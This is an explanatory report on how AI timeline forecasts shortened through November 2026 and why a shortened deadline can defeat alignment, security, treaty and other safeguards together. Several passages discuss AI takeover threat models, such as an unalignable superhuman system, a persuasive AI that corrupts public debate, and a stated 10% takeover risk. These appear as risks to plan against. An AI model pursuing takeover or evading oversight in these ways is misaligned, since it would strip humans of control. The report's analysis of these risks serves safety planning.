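# What happens to AI transition plans when timelines suddenly shorten

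## What AI timelines and transition plans are

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. A transition plan is a proposed set of actions to help society get safely through the arrival of AI at that level. Plans depend on timelines because most safeguards take years to build. In November 2026, some prominent timelines shortened within days. On November 5, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, released a study of how much AI was speeding up research at one of the leading AI companies, under the title *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought fully automated AI research was likely to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately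 slowed development. In August, the forecaster among them who expected it soonest had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Many plans are written for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. A sensible plan for transformative AI arriving in 2035 can be useless if it arrives in 2028.

### A timeline is a probability distribution

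A timeline is a probability distribution giving the chance that the milestone will have arrived by each date. People usually quote it as a single year, normally the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived.

A median forecast doesn't show how widely the possible arrival dates are spread. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland's median for the full automation of coding was mid-2032, but he put a 10% chance on arrival by mid-2027 and another 10% on arrival after 2085. If a government timed its safeguards to be complete in mid-2032, it would have a 50% chance of being late and a 10% chance of being late by five years or more, even if Lifland's distribution was perfectly calibrated.

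The Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions*, which predates the November revisions, gives a similar spread for when AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, with a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Anyone who planned for 2034, the middle date, would be accepting a one-in-four chance of such AI arriving at least seven years early.

The most likely single year (the mode) can also differ from the median. When a distribution has a long late tail, the mode comes before the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used 2027 in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, because it was then their modal year, though their medians were somewhat later. Enough readers took the title as a firm prediction that the team added a clarifying note to the page in November 2025.

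### The date depends on the milestone

Anyone giving a timeline also has to specify what is arriving. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. The two milestones sound nearly the same, but the difference in wording moved the median answer by 69 years.

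The group's solution is to forecast narrower milestones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI for which a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Research also requires choosing experiments and learning the right things from them, a skill the group calls research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has that skill as well, to the point that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

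Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, not just research. A system meets the group's working test for TED-AI if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. Superintelligence is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the group's model, its lead over the best human must be twice as large as the best human's lead over the median professional.

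The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence, and nobody knows how long it would last. In some of the group's simulations it takes months, while in others progress stalls until more computing power is available. In December 2025, Lifland estimated a 30% chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance in under three years. A planner who confuses "SAR in 2027" with "superintelligence in 2027" could therefore be wrong by months or by many years.

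The most important date for planning may be the point of no return, which Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* defines as the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day could pass unnoticed. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a superhuman system is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue the goals its developers intend), rivals will soon build their own, and there is no time left to persuade them not to. The outcome is already fixed, even though the AI might need years more to take control of anything.

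Astral Codex Ten defines the point more strictly, as the moment when humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Kokotajlo's point could come much earlier. He also imagines a fairly weak AI, good only at persuasion, that damages public debate so badly that no government will take the risk seriously. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people may have in mind when they talk about timelines, from the development of a system with a particular capability to the death of every human.

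### Layers, lead time and remaining time

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is one example of a transition plan. It is a recommendation written as a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The date in the title is therefore the plan's target rather than a forecast.

Plans of this kind combine several kinds of safeguard, or layers. This report follows five:

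- alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend
- security, which protects trained models and research secrets from theft
- international agreements
- domestic institutions, meaning laws, regulators and independent evaluators
- public support, without which governments are unlikely to sustain the rest

Having several transition plans means that one can work where another fails. They don't provide this backup if a single cause, such as a shortened deadline, makes several of them fail together, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

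Each layer has a lead time, *L*, which runs from the decision to build the safeguard until it starts protecting people. The critical path, the longest chain of tasks that people must do in order, sets the minimum lead time, and extra money or staff can't always shorten it. The layer's remaining time, *R*, runs from now until the arrival of the capability it must be ready for. If work starts today, the layer will be ready in time only if *L* ≤ *R*. Its slack is *R* − *L*.

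*R* differs between layers. Protection against the theft of a SAR has to be in place before a company trains one, but a program for workers displaced by TED-AI could come somewhat later. Governments or companies can lengthen *R* through pacing (deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance) or a pause (halting all or a stated part of frontier development for a period).

### Timeline shocks and the four cases

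A timeline shock is a large fall in estimated remaining time that comes faster than planners can rewrite their plans. Remaining time shrinks by a year every year anyway, so only the fall beyond that counts. How large the fall must be depends on the plan. A useful threshold is a fall that pushes *R* below *L* for at least one layer that previously had slack. By that threshold, a two-year revision would be a shock to a plan with one year of slack but not to a plan with five.

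The speed of the revision matters as much as its size. On August 16, 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. The November revision came twelve weeks later, and very few treaties or security programs can be redesigned in that time.

A shock is a change in when people expect AI to arrive, which can happen without any change in when it will actually arrive. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's median forecast for full coding automation moved roughly three to five years later with its new model, and the group attributed more of the change to better modeling than to new evidence. Beliefs can also lag behind events. Mowshowitz complains that people should have made many of the November revisions months earlier, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already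 saying about their internal pace.

The two kinds of change combine to give four cases. For example, a government might adopt a plan in January 2025 for superintelligence arriving in January 2035. The plan has two safeguards, whose lead times are invented for this example. A treaty takes six years, and diplomats start on it at once. A security program takes two years, and because there seems to be no hurry, officials schedule it for January 2030. In January 2026, the forecast either moves to January 2028 or stays at January 2035.

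| Case | Forecast from 2026 | Actual arrival | Security program | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrival, foreseen | 2028 | 2028 | Just ready, if officials start at once | Three years late |
| Early arrival, unforeseen | 2035 | 2028 | Not begun | Three years late |
| False alarm | 2028 | 2035 | Ready seven years early | Depends on whether diplomats keep going |
| No change | 2035 | 2035 | Ready in 2032 | Ready in 2031 |

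When AI arrives early, the warning lets the government finish the security program but not the treaty, which still needs five years when only two are left. Foresight helps a safeguard only if the safeguard can be completed in the time between the warning and AI's arrival. The warning also lets the government seek a pause or a much smaller agreement while there is still time to get one. Without the warning, the government reaches January 2028 with half a treaty, which protects nobody, and an unfinished security program that it could easily have completed.

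A false alarm can ruin a plan that would have worked. Suppose a forecast of superintelligence by January 2028 leads the government to give up on the treaty in 2026 and reassign the diplomats, but the forecast turns out to be wrong. If the diplomats start again from scratch in January 2028, they finish in January 2034, with a year to spare. If the government doesn't accept that the alarm was false until January 2030, they finish in 2036, a year too late. If nothing changes, both safeguards are ready at least three years early, though the treaty could still be a bad one.

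In January 2026 the government sees only that the forecast has moved to 2028, so it can't tell whether this is a correct warning or a false alarm. If the forecast hadn't changed, the government couldn't tell whether AI was nine years away or two. Real forecasts make these cases even harder to separate because they are probability distributions. For example, someone who gave 10% to mid-2027 has partly foreseen an arrival in that year.

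The real revisions of November 2026 are subject to the same uncertainty. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project does, and thinks some people are overreacting. He concludes that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes 2027 and has no fallback for a later arrival. This standard seems right, and it is hard to meet. He says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.

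### Plans keyed to dates and plans keyed to capabilities

The imaginary government's plan is calendar-based, meaning its steps happen in stated years. The alternative is a capability-based plan, in which steps happen when AI systems reach stated abilities or when a safeguard reaches a stated standard.

Several AI developers already have plans of this second sort for their own models. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers name worrying capabilities in advance and set out how test results will inform decisions about developing or releasing a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) applies the same idea to countries. It proposes that governments hold superintelligence back until developers can build it safely, without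 setting a date. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits on their models' capabilities. As Kaplan describes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone.

Capability-based plans work better than calendar-based ones when beliefs about timelines are wrong. If AI arrives unexpectedly early, a calendar-based plan stays on its old schedule, while a capability-based plan changes once tests detect the new ability. In a false alarm, the tests detect no new ability, so nobody cancels the treaty.

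The weak point of such plans is measuring whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI that "dramatically" accelerates progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes its two conditions. Overall capabilities must be advancing, or about to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research rather than, for example, to faster growth in computing power. In its stock-offering prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's report that same week and concluded that the company had already crossed it. Outsiders can't easily check who is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that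 METR had found most informative.

AI models can also cross a threshold without anyone noticing for a while. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The review came almost four months after that date, and some forecasters think a takeoff could last less than a year. The problem may be getting worse, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure.

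Even perfect tests of AI would not shorten the time it takes to build safeguards. If people have agreed to stop AI development when it crosses a threshold, and they do stop, development is delayed but even a slow safeguard can be finished before the danger arrives. If they have only agreed to start building safeguards at that point, a treaty that takes six years will be ready six years after the tests come back positive. To have it ready in time, diplomats would have to start well before any test showed that the treaty was needed, and they would have to rely on a forecast to decide when.

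## How timeline forecasts moved from 2023 to December 2026

Diplomats who began work on a treaty in 2023 because of a forecast would have seen that forecast change several times before the treaty was ready. Most of the changes shortened the timeline. One large change in December 2025 lengthened it, but the group responsible began to reverse that change within four months.

### The surveys and Metaculus around GPT-4

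AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed several hundred AI researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4. In 2022 the researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2060. In 2023 that date moved up to 2047, and the date for the full automation of all human occupations moved from 2164 to 2116.

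Both sets of medians left enough time for a government to negotiate a treaty that would take six years. More worryingly, the 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance that the first milestone would be reached by 2027.

Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from volunteers, has a question on when somebody will publicly announce the first general AI system. To count, the system has to pass a long Turing test, do well on exams and programming problems, and be able to control a robot to assemble a complicated model car. The site's median was about 2040 in late 2022 and fell to the early 2030s in the months after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The system doesn't have to beat people at everything, so the volunteers' earlier date doesn't mean that they disagreed with the researchers.

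### From *AI 2027* to August 2026

*AI 2027* was published on April 3, 2025. While the team was writing it, lead author Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion (a runaway speedup in which AI improves AI) moved from 2027 to 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post whose author also worked on the scenario. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The post suggests reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

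The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, which moved the forecast for full coding automation three to five years later, relied on METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. The forecasters extended the trend to a length they thought would amount to an Automated Coder. Lifland and colleagues later admitted that nobody knows what that length is, or whether any finite length would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how much the trend bends upward, which can change the predicted date enormously.

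Two months later, the group checked its old scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than happening in 2027 as the scenario predicted. Uplift, the speedup that AI gives to the people building it, lagged much further behind. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the team's own estimate put uplift at only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% figure mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data center construction.

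The April 2026 update moved dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project gave several reasons:

- New models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. Both forecasters had thought the time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now put this at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5.
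- Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the bar for an Automated Coder, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, at an 80% success rate.
- Some researchers at AI companies, whom the group respects, kept predicting automated research even sooner than the group did.

The second of these is a judgment rather than a measurement, and the forecast date depends heavily on it. If the horizon doubles every four months, cutting the required horizon to a third brings the date forward by about six months.

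Other forecasters also had to revise their estimates upward. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best AI's 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated that Opus 4.6, released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours. Time horizons were also becoming harder to measure. METR had so few very long tasks left that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

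That was one reason the AI Futures Project looked for other methods. In August it added two, one based on AI company revenue and one on coding uplift. All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging.

| Median date for an Automated Coder | Before the April 2026 update | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
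| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in August, had a median of January 2029. The distributions were still very wide. Lifland's middle 80% ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Kokotajlo's from January 2027 to April 2030.

At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder was nearly four years away. By August it was fifteen months away. Eight months of the difference was time that had passed, and the other two years came from Kokotajlo revising his forecast. Suppose a safeguard with a three-year lead time had to be ready for that milestone. Under the January forecast, officials who started it that month would have finished with most of a year to spare. Under the August forecast, they would have finished more than a year late even if they had started in January.

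### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The largest revision came from METR's study of internal evidence at Anthropic, whereas most forecasters study public models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

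METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR acknowledged that progress on messier work could be slower, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also reported this caveat.

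The main public evidence is a single measurement by METR, which found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The original ECI, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two. Other ways of analyzing the same kind of data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

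When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Its other explanation is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the 1.4 estimate misleading.

METR guessed that AI was causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the first part of the speedup, in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might do so soon. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration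 over the next year. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers that finding significant despite the caveats.

Most of the reasoning behind these conclusions is secret because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Cotra, it also includes METR's reasons for thinking AI was the main cause. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version.

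Bot Mutiny lists two other facts that affect how much to trust the result. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR disclosed both facts and also publicly criticized Anthropic, its host. After comparing Anthropic's published August risk report with a private version and other internal data, METR said the published one understated the acceleration under way at the time.

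Public data alone support a good objection. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onward) that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast on the ECI in mid-to-late 2024 and then stayed at that rate. This was around when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the speedup. Anthropic's models show a similar single speedup about a year later, so Anthropic might just have got the same one-time benefit late. If so, its progress would continue at the new speed without accelerating further.

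METR partly allows for this, since it accepts that other factors contributed in late 2025. The disagreement is over why Anthropic's progress is still fast a year later, and the redactions matter most for that question. It also matters a lot whether the true figure is 1.9 or 1.4. If it is 1.4 and AI causes 80% of the gain, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.3, which would have surprised few people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

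### Why the forecasters' model gave it under 4%

Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's central estimates that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three.

The speedup is surprising because AI has to help researchers far more than 1.7 times to produce it. Cotra goes through the arithmetic for a full doubling of progress:

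1. AI systems get better through more training compute and through better algorithms. AI research assistants speed up only the algorithms. For overall progress to double, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 because the estimates are uncertain.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments, which need computing power of their own. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that research output grows with the square root of labor when computing power for experiments is fixed. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labor.
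3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the higher speed for several months, the multiple has to keep growing. Cotra's guess for the present is about 10.

A tenfold uplift here means every researcher thinks, reads and codes ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because large teams coordinate badly.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters had assumed much smaller numbers. In August, Kokotajlo's median for coding uplift was 2, and he expected the part above 1 to double every five months, which gives about 2.5 by November. On Cotra's assumptions, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, a 2.5-fold uplift to all research labor would make overall progress only 1.3 or 1.4 times as fast. A 1.7-fold speedup would take an uplift of roughly four to six. AI also probably helps more with coding than with other parts of research, so the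 uplift to research labor as a whole would be lower than 2.5.

Kokotajlo settled on a coding uplift of 2, although some evidence supported a higher number. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. A METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold speedup of all employees' work very unlikely and added that believing in one would mean radically shorter timelines. Kokotajlo also used a slower growth rate than Anthropic's surveys implied, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's judgment.

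By November, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12, close to Cotra's estimate. If METR is right, the employees' answers were more accurate than the outsiders' corrections to them. Mowshowitz points out that a document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

The AI Futures Project looked for the mistake in its model, such as wrong parameter values or the wrong structure, but reached no strong conclusion. This leaves some doubt about its next forecasts.

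### The November revisions

To update quickly, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated several trends to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would exist. Anthropic had published a graph of how far it had automated different research tasks, and extrapolating it gave late 2027. Staff reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. A simple extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027, depending on how the forecasters treated uncertainty. These estimates mostly leave out further speedup from automation, which would make the dates earlier, but staff may also exaggerate how much AI helps them.

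The group also kept only the simulated futures from its existing model in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date for a SAR in those futures was February 2027. The date moved later when the group also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, because this left futures in which the speedup grew more slowly than in most of those that reached 1.7.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, since nearly all of them rely on data from one company. The February date is especially uncertain because it comes from a small group of simulations to which the model had assigned a very low probability. Those simulations may match what is actually happening, or the model may be wrong in a way that filtering can't fix.

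Based on this evidence, the forecasters settled on 2027 as the likely year for a SAR and gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They also judged that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Nine months earlier, they had thought uplift was at 17% of the level the scenario predicted.

Less than a week after the group's update, Paul Christiano told Patel in an interview (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. He thought the risk of AI taking over within that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, recently joined OpenAI's board, and wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models. His superintelligence estimate is slightly below the bottom of the range that Lifland and colleagues gave for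 TED-AI. The forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because superintelligence is the harder milestone and Christiano's deadline was about six weeks earlier.

### The case for later dates

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo published on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

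They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself without more chips. Researchers call this a software-only singularity. AI finds better algorithms, those algorithms produce better AI, and the cycle repeats many times on a roughly fixed stock of computing power. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a singularity is too weak to justify high confidence and gives it a 10% to 20% chance of happening in the next three years.

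METR's findings provide some evidence on this point. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) uses them to assess three steps in the cycle: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor produces more research, and more research produces better AI. Davidson now thinks the first step is much stronger than he previously thought, because a moderate improvement in models brought a large increase in labor. Limited computing power for experiments could hold back the second step. Progress nearly doubled without compute growing faster, which rules out the strictest view of that bottleneck, but the limit could still take effect later. The third step looks only a little stronger than before.

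Davidson therefore came to think it much more likely that AI research will soon be fully automated, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion will follow. He adds that even without an explosion, automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, a pace he thinks society can't handle.

Erdil's median forecast is 14 years away. Even so, his forecast implies at least a one in five chance that a slow safeguard, such as a treaty that takes six years, would come too late if work on it started now.

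### How earlier forecasts scored

Many short-range forecasts can already be graded, though long-range ones can't yet. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared about 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what happened. Some came from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel. Todd also scored superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events.

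| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard math problems | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
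| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open math problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted for the next six months tended to happen within six to eighteen. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

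These results give some reason to distrust late dates such as Erdil's 2040, but they don't refute them. Superforecasters and AI experts underestimated the pace of progress on most of the questions Todd could check. But most of Todd's questions are about benchmarks and revenue over a short period in which progress happened to speed up, so the misses largely share one cause and shouldn't count as separate failures. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and the full automation of work is more like those effects than like a math benchmark.

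Todd blames his early misses mostly on his habit of guessing halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, but it did. He also underrated small early gains on benchmarks. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Cotra's January forecast and Kokotajlo's August estimate of uplift were similar compromises, and both now look too low. But the fastest forecast is not always the best. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate predictions Todd examined, yet Lifland and colleagues estimated in August that events had moved at only 70% to 90% of its predicted pace.

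## Why one shortened deadline can defeat several safeguards at once

When Lifland and colleagues moved the likely arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) up to 2027, they said two safeguards would not be ready in time. They wrote that AI companies are not on track to align such a system, and that if a company trains one soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Alignment researchers and security engineers work on different problems, but the earlier date left both with too little time.

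The general argument has four premises:

1. A safeguard works only if its lead time is no longer than the remaining time (*L* ≤ *R*).
2. All safeguards have the same remaining time.
3. Most safeguards have lead times of several years.
4. A half-built safeguard protects people very little.

If these premises are all true, shortening the remaining time from nine years to two makes most of a plan's safeguards fail at once, even if they have nothing else in common. But each premise is too strong as written, so the conclusion holds only as far as the corrected premises support it.

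### Common-mode failure in engineering

In a well-known common-mode failure in 2011, one tsunami knocked out nearly all the emergency generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. A closely related term is "common-cause failure." According to *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, nearly every complex system that relies on backups has had such failures, and they account for much of the risk from nuclear power plants. Engineers have no standard definition of the term, however, and different specialists use it to mean different things.

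*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the idea to AI. Suppose a developer uses ten alignment techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, and any one that works is enough for safety. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is 10%, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

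Dung and Mai then compared seven real techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail. Extreme or sudden growth in AI capabilities could cause at least four of them to fail. One is weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. If capabilities jump, today's AI may be too weak to give its successor useful feedback. Fast progress can therefore defeat safeguards that are finished on time as well as those that are not. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory.

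### Five layers that share a deadline

Suppose a plan has five safeguards, and the remaining time is equally likely to be long or short. Each safeguard has a 90% chance of working if the time is long and a 10% chance if it is short. Overall, each has a 50% chance of failing.

If the failures were independent, all five layers would fail with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But the deadline is the same for all of them. If *s* is the chance that remaining time is short, the probability that all five fail is:

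*s* × 0.9⁵ + (1 − *s*) × 0.1⁵

When *s* is 0.5, the probability of total failure is 30%, more than nine times what it would be if the layers failed independently. A planner who assessed each layer separately would estimate its risk of failure correctly but badly underestimate the chance of losing them all. If a timeline shock raises *s* to 0.9, the probability of total failure rises to 53%.

These figures assume that one working layer is enough. Some plans need more than that, and the effect of a shared deadline depends heavily on how many layers a plan needs:

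| Chance that the plan succeeds if it needs | Independent layers, each working half the time | Shared deadline, 50% chance of short | Shared deadline, 90% chance of short |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one working layer | 97% | 70% | 47% |
| At least three | 50% | 50% | 11% |
| All five | 3% | 30% | 6% |

A shared deadline hurts a plan whose layers are backups for each other. It helps a plan that needs all five layers to work, because the layers then tend to succeed or fail together. Real transition plans are probably between these two kinds, since a stolen model can undo a lot of good alignment work, but a weak regulator might not matter much if the treaty holds. Raising the chance of a short deadline from 50% to 90% does a lot of damage to any of these plans.

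Adding more layers of the same sort helps little. With *s* at 0.5, a sixth such layer lowers the chance of total failure only from 30% to 27%. A sixth layer that works half the time regardless of the deadline would lower it to 15%, although it is no more reliable on average. Dung and Mai similarly think that in alignment research, a technique that fails under unusual conditions is often a better investment than a more reliable one that fails when all the others do.

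### Separate deadlines that move together

Protection against theft is needed sooner than help for displaced workers, so safeguards don't all have the same time left. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends timing each policy according to the evidence that matters for it. It argues that workforce policy can respond to job losses and productivity changes as they appear, while safety and security measures should be timed according to what AI systems can do.

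The argument depends only on the deadlines moving together. They usually will, because if AI research turns out to be going twice as fast as expected, nearly every later milestone will come sooner too.

The gaps between the deadlines may shrink too. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts that an early arrival would bring a faster takeoff. One reason is that if each improvement in AI takes few resources and little effort, AI will reach human level sooner and pass it more quickly. The November forecasts fit this pattern, with a real chance of both a SAR and TED-AI arriving within 2027. If a plan allowed three years between those milestones, the actual gap might be a few months.

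A slow takeoff would weaken the argument considerably. If AI automated research in 2027 but did not become superintelligent until 2032, a safeguard with a four-year lead time could be too late for the first milestone but ready for the second.

### How long the lead times are

Much of the evidence supports lead times of several years. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out that the European Union took more than three years to pass its AI Act. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. A law can also be out of date by the time it takes effect. The report gives the example of rules that apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Such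 rules may miss improvements that developers can now get by using more computing power when they run a model.

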